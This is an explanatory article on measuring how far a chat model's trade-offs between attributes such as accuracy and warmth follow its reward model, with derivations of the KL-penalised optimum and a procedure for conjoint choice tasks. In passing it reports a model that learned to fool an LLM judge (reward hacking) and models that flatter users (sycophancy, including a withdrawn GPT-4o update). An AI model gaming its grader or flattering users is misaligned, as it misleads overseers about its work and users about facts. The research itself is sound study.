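# Comparing the attribute weights of a language model's choices with those of its reward model

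## What is compared, and why the two could differ

When a language model chooses between options, it trades some attributes against others, such as accuracy against warmth in a reply or price against quality in a product. Researchers can estimate these trade-offs from its choices and express them as attribute weights. A weight is how much one more unit of an attribute changes the log-odds of choosing an option (the logarithm of the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it). Developers train most chat models using a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score. That score also depends on the answer's attributes, so it can be described with attribute weights too. Comparing the two sets of weights shows how far the trained model's priorities follow the reward and how far they come from other sources, such as earlier training.

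In an example choice task, a user writes that she has felt low all week, that she has the flu, and that she is glad the antibiotics in her drawer will clear it up. Draft A, which is more accurate, tells her only that antibiotics do nothing against a virus. Draft B, which is warmer, sympathizes with her about her week and wishes her a quick recovery, but doesn't correct her mistake.

The trained language model (the policy) "prefers" A in the sense that, when given both drafts and asked which to send, it puts, say, 69% of its probability on the letter A. The reward model scores each draft separately, alongside the user's message, instead of choosing between them. Its "preference" is just the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. If A scores 2.3 and B scores 0.3, the margin is 2.0 in A's favour. This one pair isn't enough to tell whether the two models weigh accuracy and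 warmth alike.

The two attributes conflict in practice. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models on 1,617 conversations after rewriting the replies to be warmer without changing their content. Errors on tests of factual knowledge, medical reasoning and resistance to disinformation rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and the gap between warm and original models reached 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Two models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals, or better. The training used no reward model, so imitating example replies was enough to change the balance between the attributes. This is one reason to expect that a policy's priorities might differ from its reward model's.

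### The training sequence

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so the resulting model continues text well but has no means of distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same objective to curated pairs of prompts and good responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model for later training.

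Then comes the reward model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, a job that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To turn these marks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B it states

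P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 0.8 gives 69%, and the margin of 2.0 from the flu example gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

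In practice, developers build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that returns a single number. Liu and colleagues note that if this number is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, fitting the model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. An analyst who estimates attribute weights from choices runs the same kind of regression, but on attributes that people can name instead of the model's thousands of internal features.

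Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, the policy may drift towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

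The first term is the expected score of the policy's own answers y. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers, π, has moved from the reference model's, π_ref. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Not every developer follows this recipe exactly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model, and for mathematics and code many developers now replace the reward model's score with an automatic check of the result. Commercial training also tends to combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same order of stages for ChatGPT's models, but with several reward signals in the final stage. According to OpenAI, the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's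 behaviour.

The policy and the reward model can come to differ at several points in the sequence. The policy enters reinforcement learning with priorities from pretraining and fine-tuning, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from them. It also learns only from answers it actually writes, so if it almost never produces a warm but false reply, the reward model's low score for such replies rarely has any effect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trace some of a reward model's biases to the language model it was built from, which may not be the model the policy started from.

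### Conjoint designs and attribute weights

A single choice between two drafts can't show whether draft A won because it is accurate, because it is short or because it comes first. A conjoint design separates these reasons by randomly varying several attributes at once over many tasks. The method comes from mathematical psychology. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), Green and Srinivasan popularised it in marketing research, where choices between products gradually replaced ratings of whole products. Political scientists adopted it after work by Hainmueller and colleagues in 2014.

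*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the typical forced-choice conjoint experiment. A respondent chooses between two or more profiles, such as political candidates, each described by attributes such as party, gender and education. Each attribute has a few possible values, called levels, and the researcher draws the levels of each profile jointly at random from a distribution fixed in advance. If two of the attributes are warmth and accuracy, and the researcher draws their levels independently, warm profiles are on average as accurate as cold ones, and any difference in how often respondents choose warm and cold profiles is due to warmth.

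Political scientists usually report that difference as an average marginal component effect. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines it as the average effect of one value of an attribute relative to another, when the other attributes have the same joint distribution in both cases. Log-odds are more convenient than probabilities for a comparison with a reward model, because a reward margin is already a log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model.

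Suppose, then, that each draft has a level of accuracy and a level of warmth, each low, medium or high, coded −1, 0 and 1. The simplest model of the choice is

log-odds of choosing A = w_acc × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w_warm × (warmth of A − warmth of B).

Suppose the policy's weights are 1.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for warmth, and the reward model's are 4.0 and 2.0. If A is one level more accurate and one level less warm, the policy's log-odds of choosing A are 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, which gives the 69% in the flu example. The reward model's margin is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, which gives 88%. The reward model's weights are two and a half times as large, but in both models one step of accuracy makes up for two steps of warmth. This trade-off ratio, one weight divided by another from the same model, is the natural thing to compare because it does not depend on the model's scale. The two models therefore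 weigh accuracy and warmth alike, even though their percentages differ.

Language models choose consistently enough for such weights to be useful. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) built 500 source problems, 400 for fitting and 100 for testing. Each problem had two options described by four attributes, and each attribute had three possible levels. In one version, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, and each appeared first equally often. Across eight model settings, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on the test problems, while a rule that weighted all attributes equally was about 11% less accurate.

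Attribute weights should be estimated from a model's choices rather than from its self-reports. When Freedman and Toni asked a model which attribute mattered, its answer matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were near-ties. But in 314 cases where the two disagreed, deleting the fitted attribute from the problem changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while deleting the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time.

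Two models can pick an option at different rates even when they give its attributes the same weights. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 language models choices between a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a treat as when it framed it as routine. Yet in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did the treat framing make the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory of human choice being tested predicts. A general tendency to pick the premium option can change choice rates substantially by itself, so a good design has to separate that tendency from the weights.

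### Answer attributes and option attributes

An attribute here can be a property of the answer itself, such as its length, hedging, tone or formatting, or a property of an option described in the prompt, such as its cost, its risk or the number of lives it saves. In the second case, the answer only names one of the options.

Reward models respond directly to attributes of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests five of them: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. It amplifies one feature of an answer while preserving the others, then checks whether the model's preference between the two versions matches people's. Sun and colleagues study option attributes, in this case the price and quality of products. They write a product's value as a quality weight times its quality minus a price weight times its price. The quality weight divided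 by the price weight gives the extra price that a model accepts per unit of added quality. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium product's price to the standard product's price cut premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the ratio of their qualities raised them by 44.

When a reward model scores that product choice, the two answers are "A" and "B". They have the same length, tone and structure, so any meaningful margin between their scores has to come from how the reward model processes the prompt. Its training may have prepared it poorly for this. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular sets of preference data and found that most pairs differ in verbosity, tone or writing style and hardly at all in the values expressed. It looked at stances on topics such as immigration and abortion, not at prices or risks, so extending the finding to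 prices and risks is a guess. If the guess is right, a reward model has strong, well-trained weights on answer attributes and rather accidental ones on option attributes, and a policy's weights on cost or lives are less likely to have come from the reward.

The same attribute can be an answer attribute or an option attribute, depending on the format. Accuracy and warmth are answer attributes when the reward model scores each draft as a reply to the user, and option attributes when the prompt contains both drafts and the policy names a letter. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the second format in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. In their task, a character has tasted a friend's cake and privately given it one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks to make about it. From these picks, they inferred how much weight the model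 puts on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker comes across. Measuring a policy in that format and a reward model in the other may produce a mismatch that comes from the format alone.

### Three possible findings

Suppose one step of accuracy counts as much as two steps of warmth in the reward model, but only as much as one step in the reference model. After reinforcement learning, the policy's trade-off ratio could be 2, still be 1, or be somewhere in between.

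If it is 2, the policy matches its reward model. A developer who wants a model that cares less about pleasing people can then collect different comparisons or reweight the reward signals, train again, and expect the policy to follow. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 is consistent with this, though the change was unwanted. An update made the model markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its early assessment was that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. However, OpenAI made several changes at once, and its account gives no measured weights for either the policy or the rewards. Changing the reward can also have unintended effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias towards length can push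 training towards sycophancy and confident wording instead, which is a reason to measure all the weights and not just the one being corrected.

If the ratio stays at 1, the policy has kept the reference model's trade-offs, and a new reward model would be largely wasted effort. The developer would do better to change the fine-tuning data or the starting model, or to loosen the KL penalty. Bhatia and colleagues found something similar for stances on political topics, which supervised fine-tuning largely set and standard preference training barely changed. Murthy and colleagues found that differences between two instruction-tuned starting models persisted through preference training. Neither team tested a reward model on its choice tasks, so neither result shows how far the policy's trade-offs were from the reward model's.

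A ratio between 1 and 2 would mean that both sources contribute to the policy's attribute weight. Changing the reward would then have only part of the intended effect, so a developer who wants a given shift in the policy would have to make a larger change to the reward or lower β. The useful quantity in this case is the residual weight, the part of the policy's attribute weight that the reward model's weight does not account for. It measures how much of the present priority a new reward would have to overcome. A policy's ratio might also fall outside this range, for instance if a second reward signal shaped the policy, and a comparison with one reward model would not reveal why.

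Which of these outcomes to expect depends a good deal on β, because at the exact optimum of the training objective, each of the policy's weights equals the reference model's weight plus 1/β times the reward model's weight.

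## What the training objective predicts about the policy's weights

The relation between the three models' weights follows from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

### From the objective to the weights

Take a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers. The objective is then a sum over those answers,

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

and the policy can have any probabilities π(y) that add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation using a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

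r(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c,

where c is the same for every answer. In other words, the policy's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β).

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it would take a sum over every possible answer, which isn't feasible for a language model, but it cancels when the equation for answer B is subtracted from the equation for answer A:

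log( π(A)/π(B) ) = log( π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β.

The policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward margin divided by β. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) solve this equation for the reward margin, which equals β times the change in log-odds from the reference model to the policy. DPO relies on this rearrangement, so a DPO policy also has an implied reward.

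Now suppose that the reference model's log-odds and the reward margin are both weighted sums of attribute differences, as in the conjoint model above. The equation then holds attribute by attribute:

policy weight = reference weight + reward weight / β.

The residual weight is therefore the reference weight. Tendencies unrelated to the attributes carry over to the policy in the same way. If the reference model favours whichever option comes first by 0.5 log-odds, and the reward model's scores don't depend on order, the policy keeps the full 0.5.

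### An example with two attributes

Suppose the reference model has weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 1.2 on warmth, and the reward model has weights of 2.0 and 0.5. In the flu example, draft A is one level more accurate and one level less warm than draft B. The last column of the table gives the probability of choosing draft A, which for the reward model is the Bradley-Terry probability.

| Model | Accuracy weight | Warmth weight | Ratio | Change from reference | Chooses A |
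|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | | 31% |
| Reward model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 | | 82% |
| Policy, β = 2 | 1.4 | 1.45 | 0.97 | 1.0 and 0.25 | 49% |
| Policy, β = 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 4.0 and 1.0 | 90% |
| Policy, β = 0.1 | 20.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 20.0 and 5.0 | over 99.99% |

As β falls, the policy's trade-off ratio moves from near 1 towards the reward model's 4, but it does not reach 4 at any positive β. The changes in the two weights, however, have a ratio of exactly 4 in every row. An analyst who has the reference model can therefore test the prediction without knowing β, by subtracting the reference weights from the policy's and comparing the changes with the reward weights. Without the reference model, a policy ratio of 2 could mean that training followed this reward model closely from a very different starting point, or that it followed a different reward.

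Choice rates can mislead readers about relative weights. At β = 0.5, the policy chooses the accurate draft 90% of the time, compared with the 82% implied by the reward model's margin, even though the policy gives warmth more weight relative to accuracy than the reward model does. Dividing by a β below 1 increases all the reward's weights by the same factor, which makes choices more decisive without changing the reward's trade-off between warmth and accuracy.

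The policy's ratio lies between the other two ratios only because both models have positive warmth weights. If the reward model's warmth weight were −0.6 instead, the policy's warmth weight at β = 0.5 would be 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the ratio of accuracy to warmth would be undefined. Near that point, small errors in the warmth weight would change the ratio greatly. Comparing the changes in weights avoids this problem unless the reward model's weight in the denominator is close to zero.

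### Reading a published β

A value such as β = 0.1 means little without the scale of the reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If a developer halves every score before reinforcement learning, the reward weights in the formula are halved too, so an analyst who uses scores from the released reward model has to halve them as well.

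Some papers also use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the optimal policy is proportional to the base model's probability times exp(β × reward), so a large β means a weak penalty. A later formula in the same paper, for the reward implied by two models' probabilities, uses β in the usual sense. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also writes the KL coefficient as 1/β, and in one experiment sets that coefficient to 10, which makes β 0.1. A reader who mistook this β for the KL coefficient would predict policy weights of 20.4 and 6.2 in the example above, when the right values are 0.6 and 1.25. Liu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the coefficient τ.

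### Why the reference model biases the result

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, instead want the policy's probabilities to reproduce the split in people's preferences that the reward model has learned. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers, the policy should give that answer 60% of the probability it puts on the two. They show that training with a KL penalty generally doesn't achieve this, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

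One of their sample prompts asks for a drink suggestion, with coffee and tea as the two answers. Suppose the reward model implies a 0.6 preference for coffee, the reference model gives coffee a probability of 0.2 against tea's 0.8, and β is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the two sources and renormalises:

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27.

The policy suggests tea most of the time, although the reward favours coffee. The reward adds 0.41 to the log-odds of coffee, but the reference model contributes −1.39. With β = 1, the policy would match the 0.6 probability of coffee implied by the reward only if the reference model were indifferent between the two answers and so contributed zero.

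No single value of β corrects every pair, because the reference model's preference varies from one pair to the next. A β of about 0.23 would bring the policy to 0.6 on this pair, but it would give 0.86 on another pair with the same reward preference and an indifferent reference model.

Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference model's influence either. The f-divergences, which include KL, measure the distance between two distributions using a convex function f of their probability ratio. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimal policy still contains the reference probability as a factor, and only the factor that depends on the reward changes. The reference model's attribute weights therefore still enter the policy's weights in full, but the reward's contribution is no longer its margin divided by β. The policy's weights then don't match the reward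 model's even when β is 1 and the reference model is indifferent.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of the two answers a probability of zero, and the policy does too, whatever the reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence of tokens can still be extremely small. Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's preference within each pair was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

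They suspect answer length is responsible. The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the answer gets longer, and two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities for that reason alone. An analyst who compares the probabilities of whole drafts may therefore find a reference weight on brevity far larger than those on accuracy and warmth. Asking the policy for a single letter removes the length difference, but it also means measuring a different pair of answers.

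### How the matching regulariser works

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues look for a term R(π) that can replace the KL penalty and make the optimal policy proportional to exp(r). With R added to the reward, the condition for a maximum is

r + R(π) + π R′(π) + λ = 0.

At the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives the differential equation R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant, whose solution is

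R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two terms with constants add a fixed amount to the objective and can be dropped. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The training objective is then the expected reward plus the entropy, with no adjustable coefficient, so the policy's log-odds equal the reward margin. In the accuracy and warmth example, the policy's weights would be 2.0 and 0.5, the same as the reward model's.

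Removing the reference model also removes what kept the text fluent. Nonsense strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, and the reward model has learned little about them. With OPT-1.3B, the matching regulariser raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a conditional version that uses the entropy term where the reference probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL term below it.

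With this version, the average KL divergence between the policy's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are real improvements, but a divergence of 1.57 is still large. A policy would reach it on a single pair by being certain of an answer to which the reward model gave a probability of only 21%. In the Llama comparison, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, so the choice of regulariser changed an attribute of the answers even with the same kind of reward.

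Whether the original mismatch is a bias depends on the goal. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match annotators' preferences only where there is no single correct answer. If 12% of annotators liked a reply recommending antibiotics for the flu, nobody would want the policy to give that reply 12% of the time. The narrower result that matters for comparing weights is that, under a KL penalty, the policy's weights still include the reference model's, even after perfect optimisation of a perfect reward model.

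### Where the formula can fail

The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that developers of large language models do not compute the exact solution and that PPO only approximates it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the gap between a policy's value on the objective and the best possible value equals the KL coefficient β times the KL divergence between the policy and the optimal policy. A gap of 0.05 means a divergence of 0.1 when β is 0.5, but 5 when β is 0.01. So when β is small, a policy's value can be close to the best possible while its probabilities are still far from the predicted ones. The divergence is also an average over answers the policy tends to write, so it barely reflects errors on pairs of answers that the policy almost never produces.

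Experiments with reference resets show that how training approaches the optimum also affects the result. In a reset, the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy and continues training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the optimum after i such rounds is the same as that of an ordinary run with β divided by i. Five rounds at β = 0.5 should therefore produce the same weights as an ordinary run at β = 0.1. But when they trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts, lowering β in an ordinary run could not match resetting. With resets, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training with a fixed penalty. If both methods had reached their theoretical optima, a suitable β should have closed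 the gap.

A second assumption is that the test prompts resemble the training prompts. The algebra treats each prompt separately, but training improves the objective only on the prompts that developers include. On other prompts, the policy's log-odds depend on how the network generalises. A task with two lettered product descriptions and four attributes each may be unlike anything in the training set, in which case the formula describes what would have happened if the developer had trained on such tasks. Even on familiar prompts, the reward margin has to be the difference in score between the answers the policy chooses between. If the policy replies with a letter, the relevant scores are those of the two letters, which may not track the scores of the two drafts.

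The formula also assumes a single reward. When a developer adds several rewards, their weights add as well. Suppose a second signal, perhaps based on users' ratings, puts a weight of 1.0 on warmth and none on accuracy. At β = 0.5, the policy's warmth weight rises from 2.2 to 4.2. An analyst who knew only about the original reward model would calculate a residual warmth weight of 3.2 and might attribute it all to the reference model, which contributes only 1.2. The effects of successive training stages add up in a similar way, since the policy from one stage usually serves as the reference model for the next. The reference weights have to come from the model just before the stage being studied, or the change will include the effects of other rewards.

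### Training without a KL penalty

Finally, β has to be above zero. In recent practice, whether it is depends largely on the type of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model as typical for training on a learned reward model. Developers often omit the penalty when the reward comes from automatic checks of mathematics or code. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) sets β to zero throughout, on the grounds that a rule-based check does not become less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, and that dropping the reference model saves memory and computation. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as models trained on verifiable rewards without the penalty, and Kimi as an exception trained with it for stability.

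Their experiments with grade-school mathematics problems show why the type of reward matters. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained on a rule-based reward reached 72.9% accuracy without a KL penalty and 72.4% with one. When another language model judged the answers instead, training without the penalty reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, because the policy learned to fool the judge, while training with the penalty raised it to 55.5%. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by penalising large gradients instead of using a KL penalty, including with learned reward models. An analyst therefore can't infer that β is positive just because a reward model was used.

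Other recipes fall in between. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, uses a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, so there is no single β to put into the formula. In a run with no penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving sooner. In a translation experiment in *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), training without the penalty still produced large early gains in quality, but answers tended to grow longer as training went on. The penalty had apparently been limiting an increase in length that the quality gains did not require.

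When β is zero, the objective no longer includes the reference model. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimal policy then always gives an answer with the highest reward, even if annotators preferred it by only 51% to 49%. Its log-odds are infinite, so it has no finite attribute weights to compare. Actual policies have finite weights because training stops long before that point.

Stopping early leaves a residual weight for a simple reason. Imagine an idealised update that adds a small multiple η of the reward to the log-probability of every answer and then renormalises. After t updates,

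log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + η t r(y) + c,

which is the same as the optimum of a penalised run with β = 1/(ηt). *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes the same correspondence between the strength of a penalty and a learning rate. With η = 0.02, a hundred updates give the weights for β = 0.5 in the table, 4.4 and 2.2. A thousand give 40.4 and 11.2, with a ratio of 3.6. The reference weights are still there in full, but the reward's contribution has outgrown them.

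In practice, training uses only answers the policy generates, so the log-probability of a rare answer may barely change. The residual can then be larger for some attributes than for others, and the changes in the weights may not have the reward model's ratio of 4, even if the developer used only one reward.

This also limits how far early stopping can correct the bias that Xiao and colleagues describe. Early stopping, which they mention as a partial remedy, does keep the policy's choices from becoming too extreme. But in the idealised case it reduces only the reward's contribution, so it leaves the policy's trade-off ratio closer to the reference model's than longer training would.

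## Putting the same choice tasks to the policy and the reward model

Checking this prediction requires attribute weights for the policy, the reference model and the reward model, measured on the same tasks. No published study appears to have run one conjoint design on all three, so the procedure here combines methods from studies that each tested only one kind of model.

### Choosing the models

The comparison needs at least the policy, its reference model and its reward model. It also helps to test the base models behind the policy and the reward model. If the policy weighs accuracy and warmth the way the reward model does, both may have inherited that weighting from a shared base model, and the analyst can only find out by testing the base model.

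A reward model's base is an ordinary language model, so the analyst can give it the choice tasks in the same way as the policy. The analyst should note whether the base is pretrained only or instruction-tuned. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) lists the base models of several popular reward models. Skywork-8B, for example, started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can answer the policy's prompt unchanged. A pretrained-only model may continue the question instead of answering it, so its prompt should end in a cue such as "Answer:". The analyst should also check that A and B together get most of the probability.

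Few developers publish all of these models, and the clearest examples date from 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA's set is probably the most complete. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct is the policy, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward is the reward model, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is both the reference model and the reward model's base. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) published several PPO-trained policies in its Tulu 2.5 family together with their reward models. Starling-LM-7B and Beaver-7B are older pairs. Beaver's developers also used a separate cost model to penalise harmful answers, so its reward model provided only part of the reward. Models with the same family name don't always belong together. For example, AI2 released Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM to accompany a benchmark, not as the reward behind its Tulu 3 policies.

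A DPO policy can't substitute for a missing reward model. Of the 27 "reward models" that Ghazaryan and Dönmez test, 16 are dedicated reward models and 11 are policies trained on preferences, which they score through the implied reward. That works for their purpose of finding out what each model favours. But comparing a policy's weights with those of its implied reward would be circular, because the implied reward comes from the policy's own probabilities and would match the policy whatever its weights were.

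### Attributes, levels and texts

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026), a language model chooses between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta. Each flight costs $200 or $350 and takes two or five hours, so there are four possible versions of each flight and 16 tasks. In four tasks the flights are identical. In ten, one flight is better on at least one attribute and worse on neither. Only two tasks involve a trade-off between price and travel time.

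A model's choice between identical flights shows any bias towards a letter or a position. The one-sided tasks show whether it uses the attributes. All four models that Mohammadi tested passed this check, giving the better flight a probability above 0.9 in all ten tasks. A design with four attributes and three levels has 6,561 possible tasks, so the analyst would draw a random sample and add some identical and one-sided pairs.

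Attributes of a reply are harder to vary than prices and travel times, which fit into a fixed sentence, because rewriting a reply to make it warmer usually changes other things as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* addresses this by having a language model rewrite a reply to add more of a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. The test pair consists of these two rewrites, without the original. If rewriting also tends to make text smoother or more formal, it affects both replies, and most of that effect cancels.

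The study built 100 pairs for each of its five features and had three people judge each pair. Its four reward models disagreed with the majority human judgment on 39.4% of the pairs. The study also had three chat models judge the same pairs. They chose the more sycophantic reply about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models chose it at a similar rate to people. The chat models saw both replies at once, as a policy does when it picks a letter, whereas the reward models scored each reply alone. The gap could come from that difference in format or from differences between the models themselves, since none of the reward models was used to train any of the chat models.

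Changing one word in a sentence can require changing another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compare sentences meant to differ only in a pronoun, but in 34 of 240 pairs, replacing "she" with "they" also changes "was" to "were". Skywork-8B chose "they" in 76% of those pairs and in 54% of the rest, so its apparent preference for the neutral pronoun is partly due to the verb. For attributes such as warmth, it is sensible to write several versions of each level and have people rate them on every attribute, including those that should stay constant.

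### Order and wording

Suppose the policy adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever draft comes first. In the flu example, the attributes alone give the accurate draft log-odds of 0.8, so its total is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 when it is listed first and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 when it is listed second. The average, 0.8, is the effect of the attributes, and half the difference, 0.5, is the effect of order. The analyst should therefore run each task in both orders. Randomising the order also removes the bias on average, but leaves more noise in the weights. The letters used as labels can also have an effect, which the analyst can separate from position by labelling the first draft B in half of the runs.

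Other details of the prompt also affect the models' choices. When Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the flight question, the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Five blank lines lowered the same probability for Google's Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. Asking the same question repeatedly would not reveal this sensitivity, because the probabilities stay the same unless the text changes.

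A constant bias towards one letter does little harm because it cancels when the options swap places. A change in the attribute weights is a bigger problem. Raising flight A's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 in the original wording. After ten small edits that left the flights unchanged, such as "Option" for "Flight" and a semicolon for a comma, the same price rise lowered them by only 2.50, almost a quarter less. An analyst who used one wording for the policy and another for the reward model could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference in priorities.

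Mohammadi also compares the edits with the price change using the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. By this measure, the ten edits together had a larger effect than the $150 price change on half of the 16 flight tasks for two of the models. For the two Gemma models, the price change had the larger effect on three quarters of the tasks. The best protection against wording effects is to write several equivalent wordings in advance and give all of them to every model. The spread of a weight across wordings then shows how large a difference between two models has to be to be meaningful.

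In a second analysis, Mohammadi divides the credit for an answer among all the words of the prompt by comparing the prompt with a version in which the words are blanked out. In one flight task, the prices and travel times received only 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer, and the most influential word was the "B" in the instruction to answer A or B. But the attribute values' share depends heavily on how the words are grouped. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1% when each word counted separately and 64.7% when all words other than the attribute values counted as one. Models with low shares also passed all the one-sided tasks. A low share is therefore compatible with stable attribute weights, and the change in the price effect across wordings is better evidence of how stable they are.

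### Collecting the policy's choices

With open weights, the analyst can run each prompt once, read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply, and take the logarithm of their ratio. Probability on other tokens doesn't affect this ratio, but if those tokens hold a lot of it, the model would usually have begun its reply some other way, and the prompt needs a clearer instruction.

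Log-odds also show changes that are hard to see in probabilities. When Mohammadi varied the number of blank lines, Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above one in a thousand. Its choice therefore looked stable, but its log-odds varied over a range of 5.19.

If a model's probabilities aren't available, the analyst has to sample answers and count them. With 100 answers and a true probability of 69%, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.22. For estimating weights, spreading those answers over many different tasks is usually better than repeating a few tasks. Forcing the answer into a structured format can add hidden text to the prompt, so it counts as a change of wording.

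Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they choose, so they need different treatment. Mohammadi switched reasoning off or, for Muse Glimmer, set it to its lowest level and supplied a fixed opening, so that the next token was the answer. This takes little compute and gives exact probabilities, but it measures the model in a mode that reinforcement learning may have trained very little.

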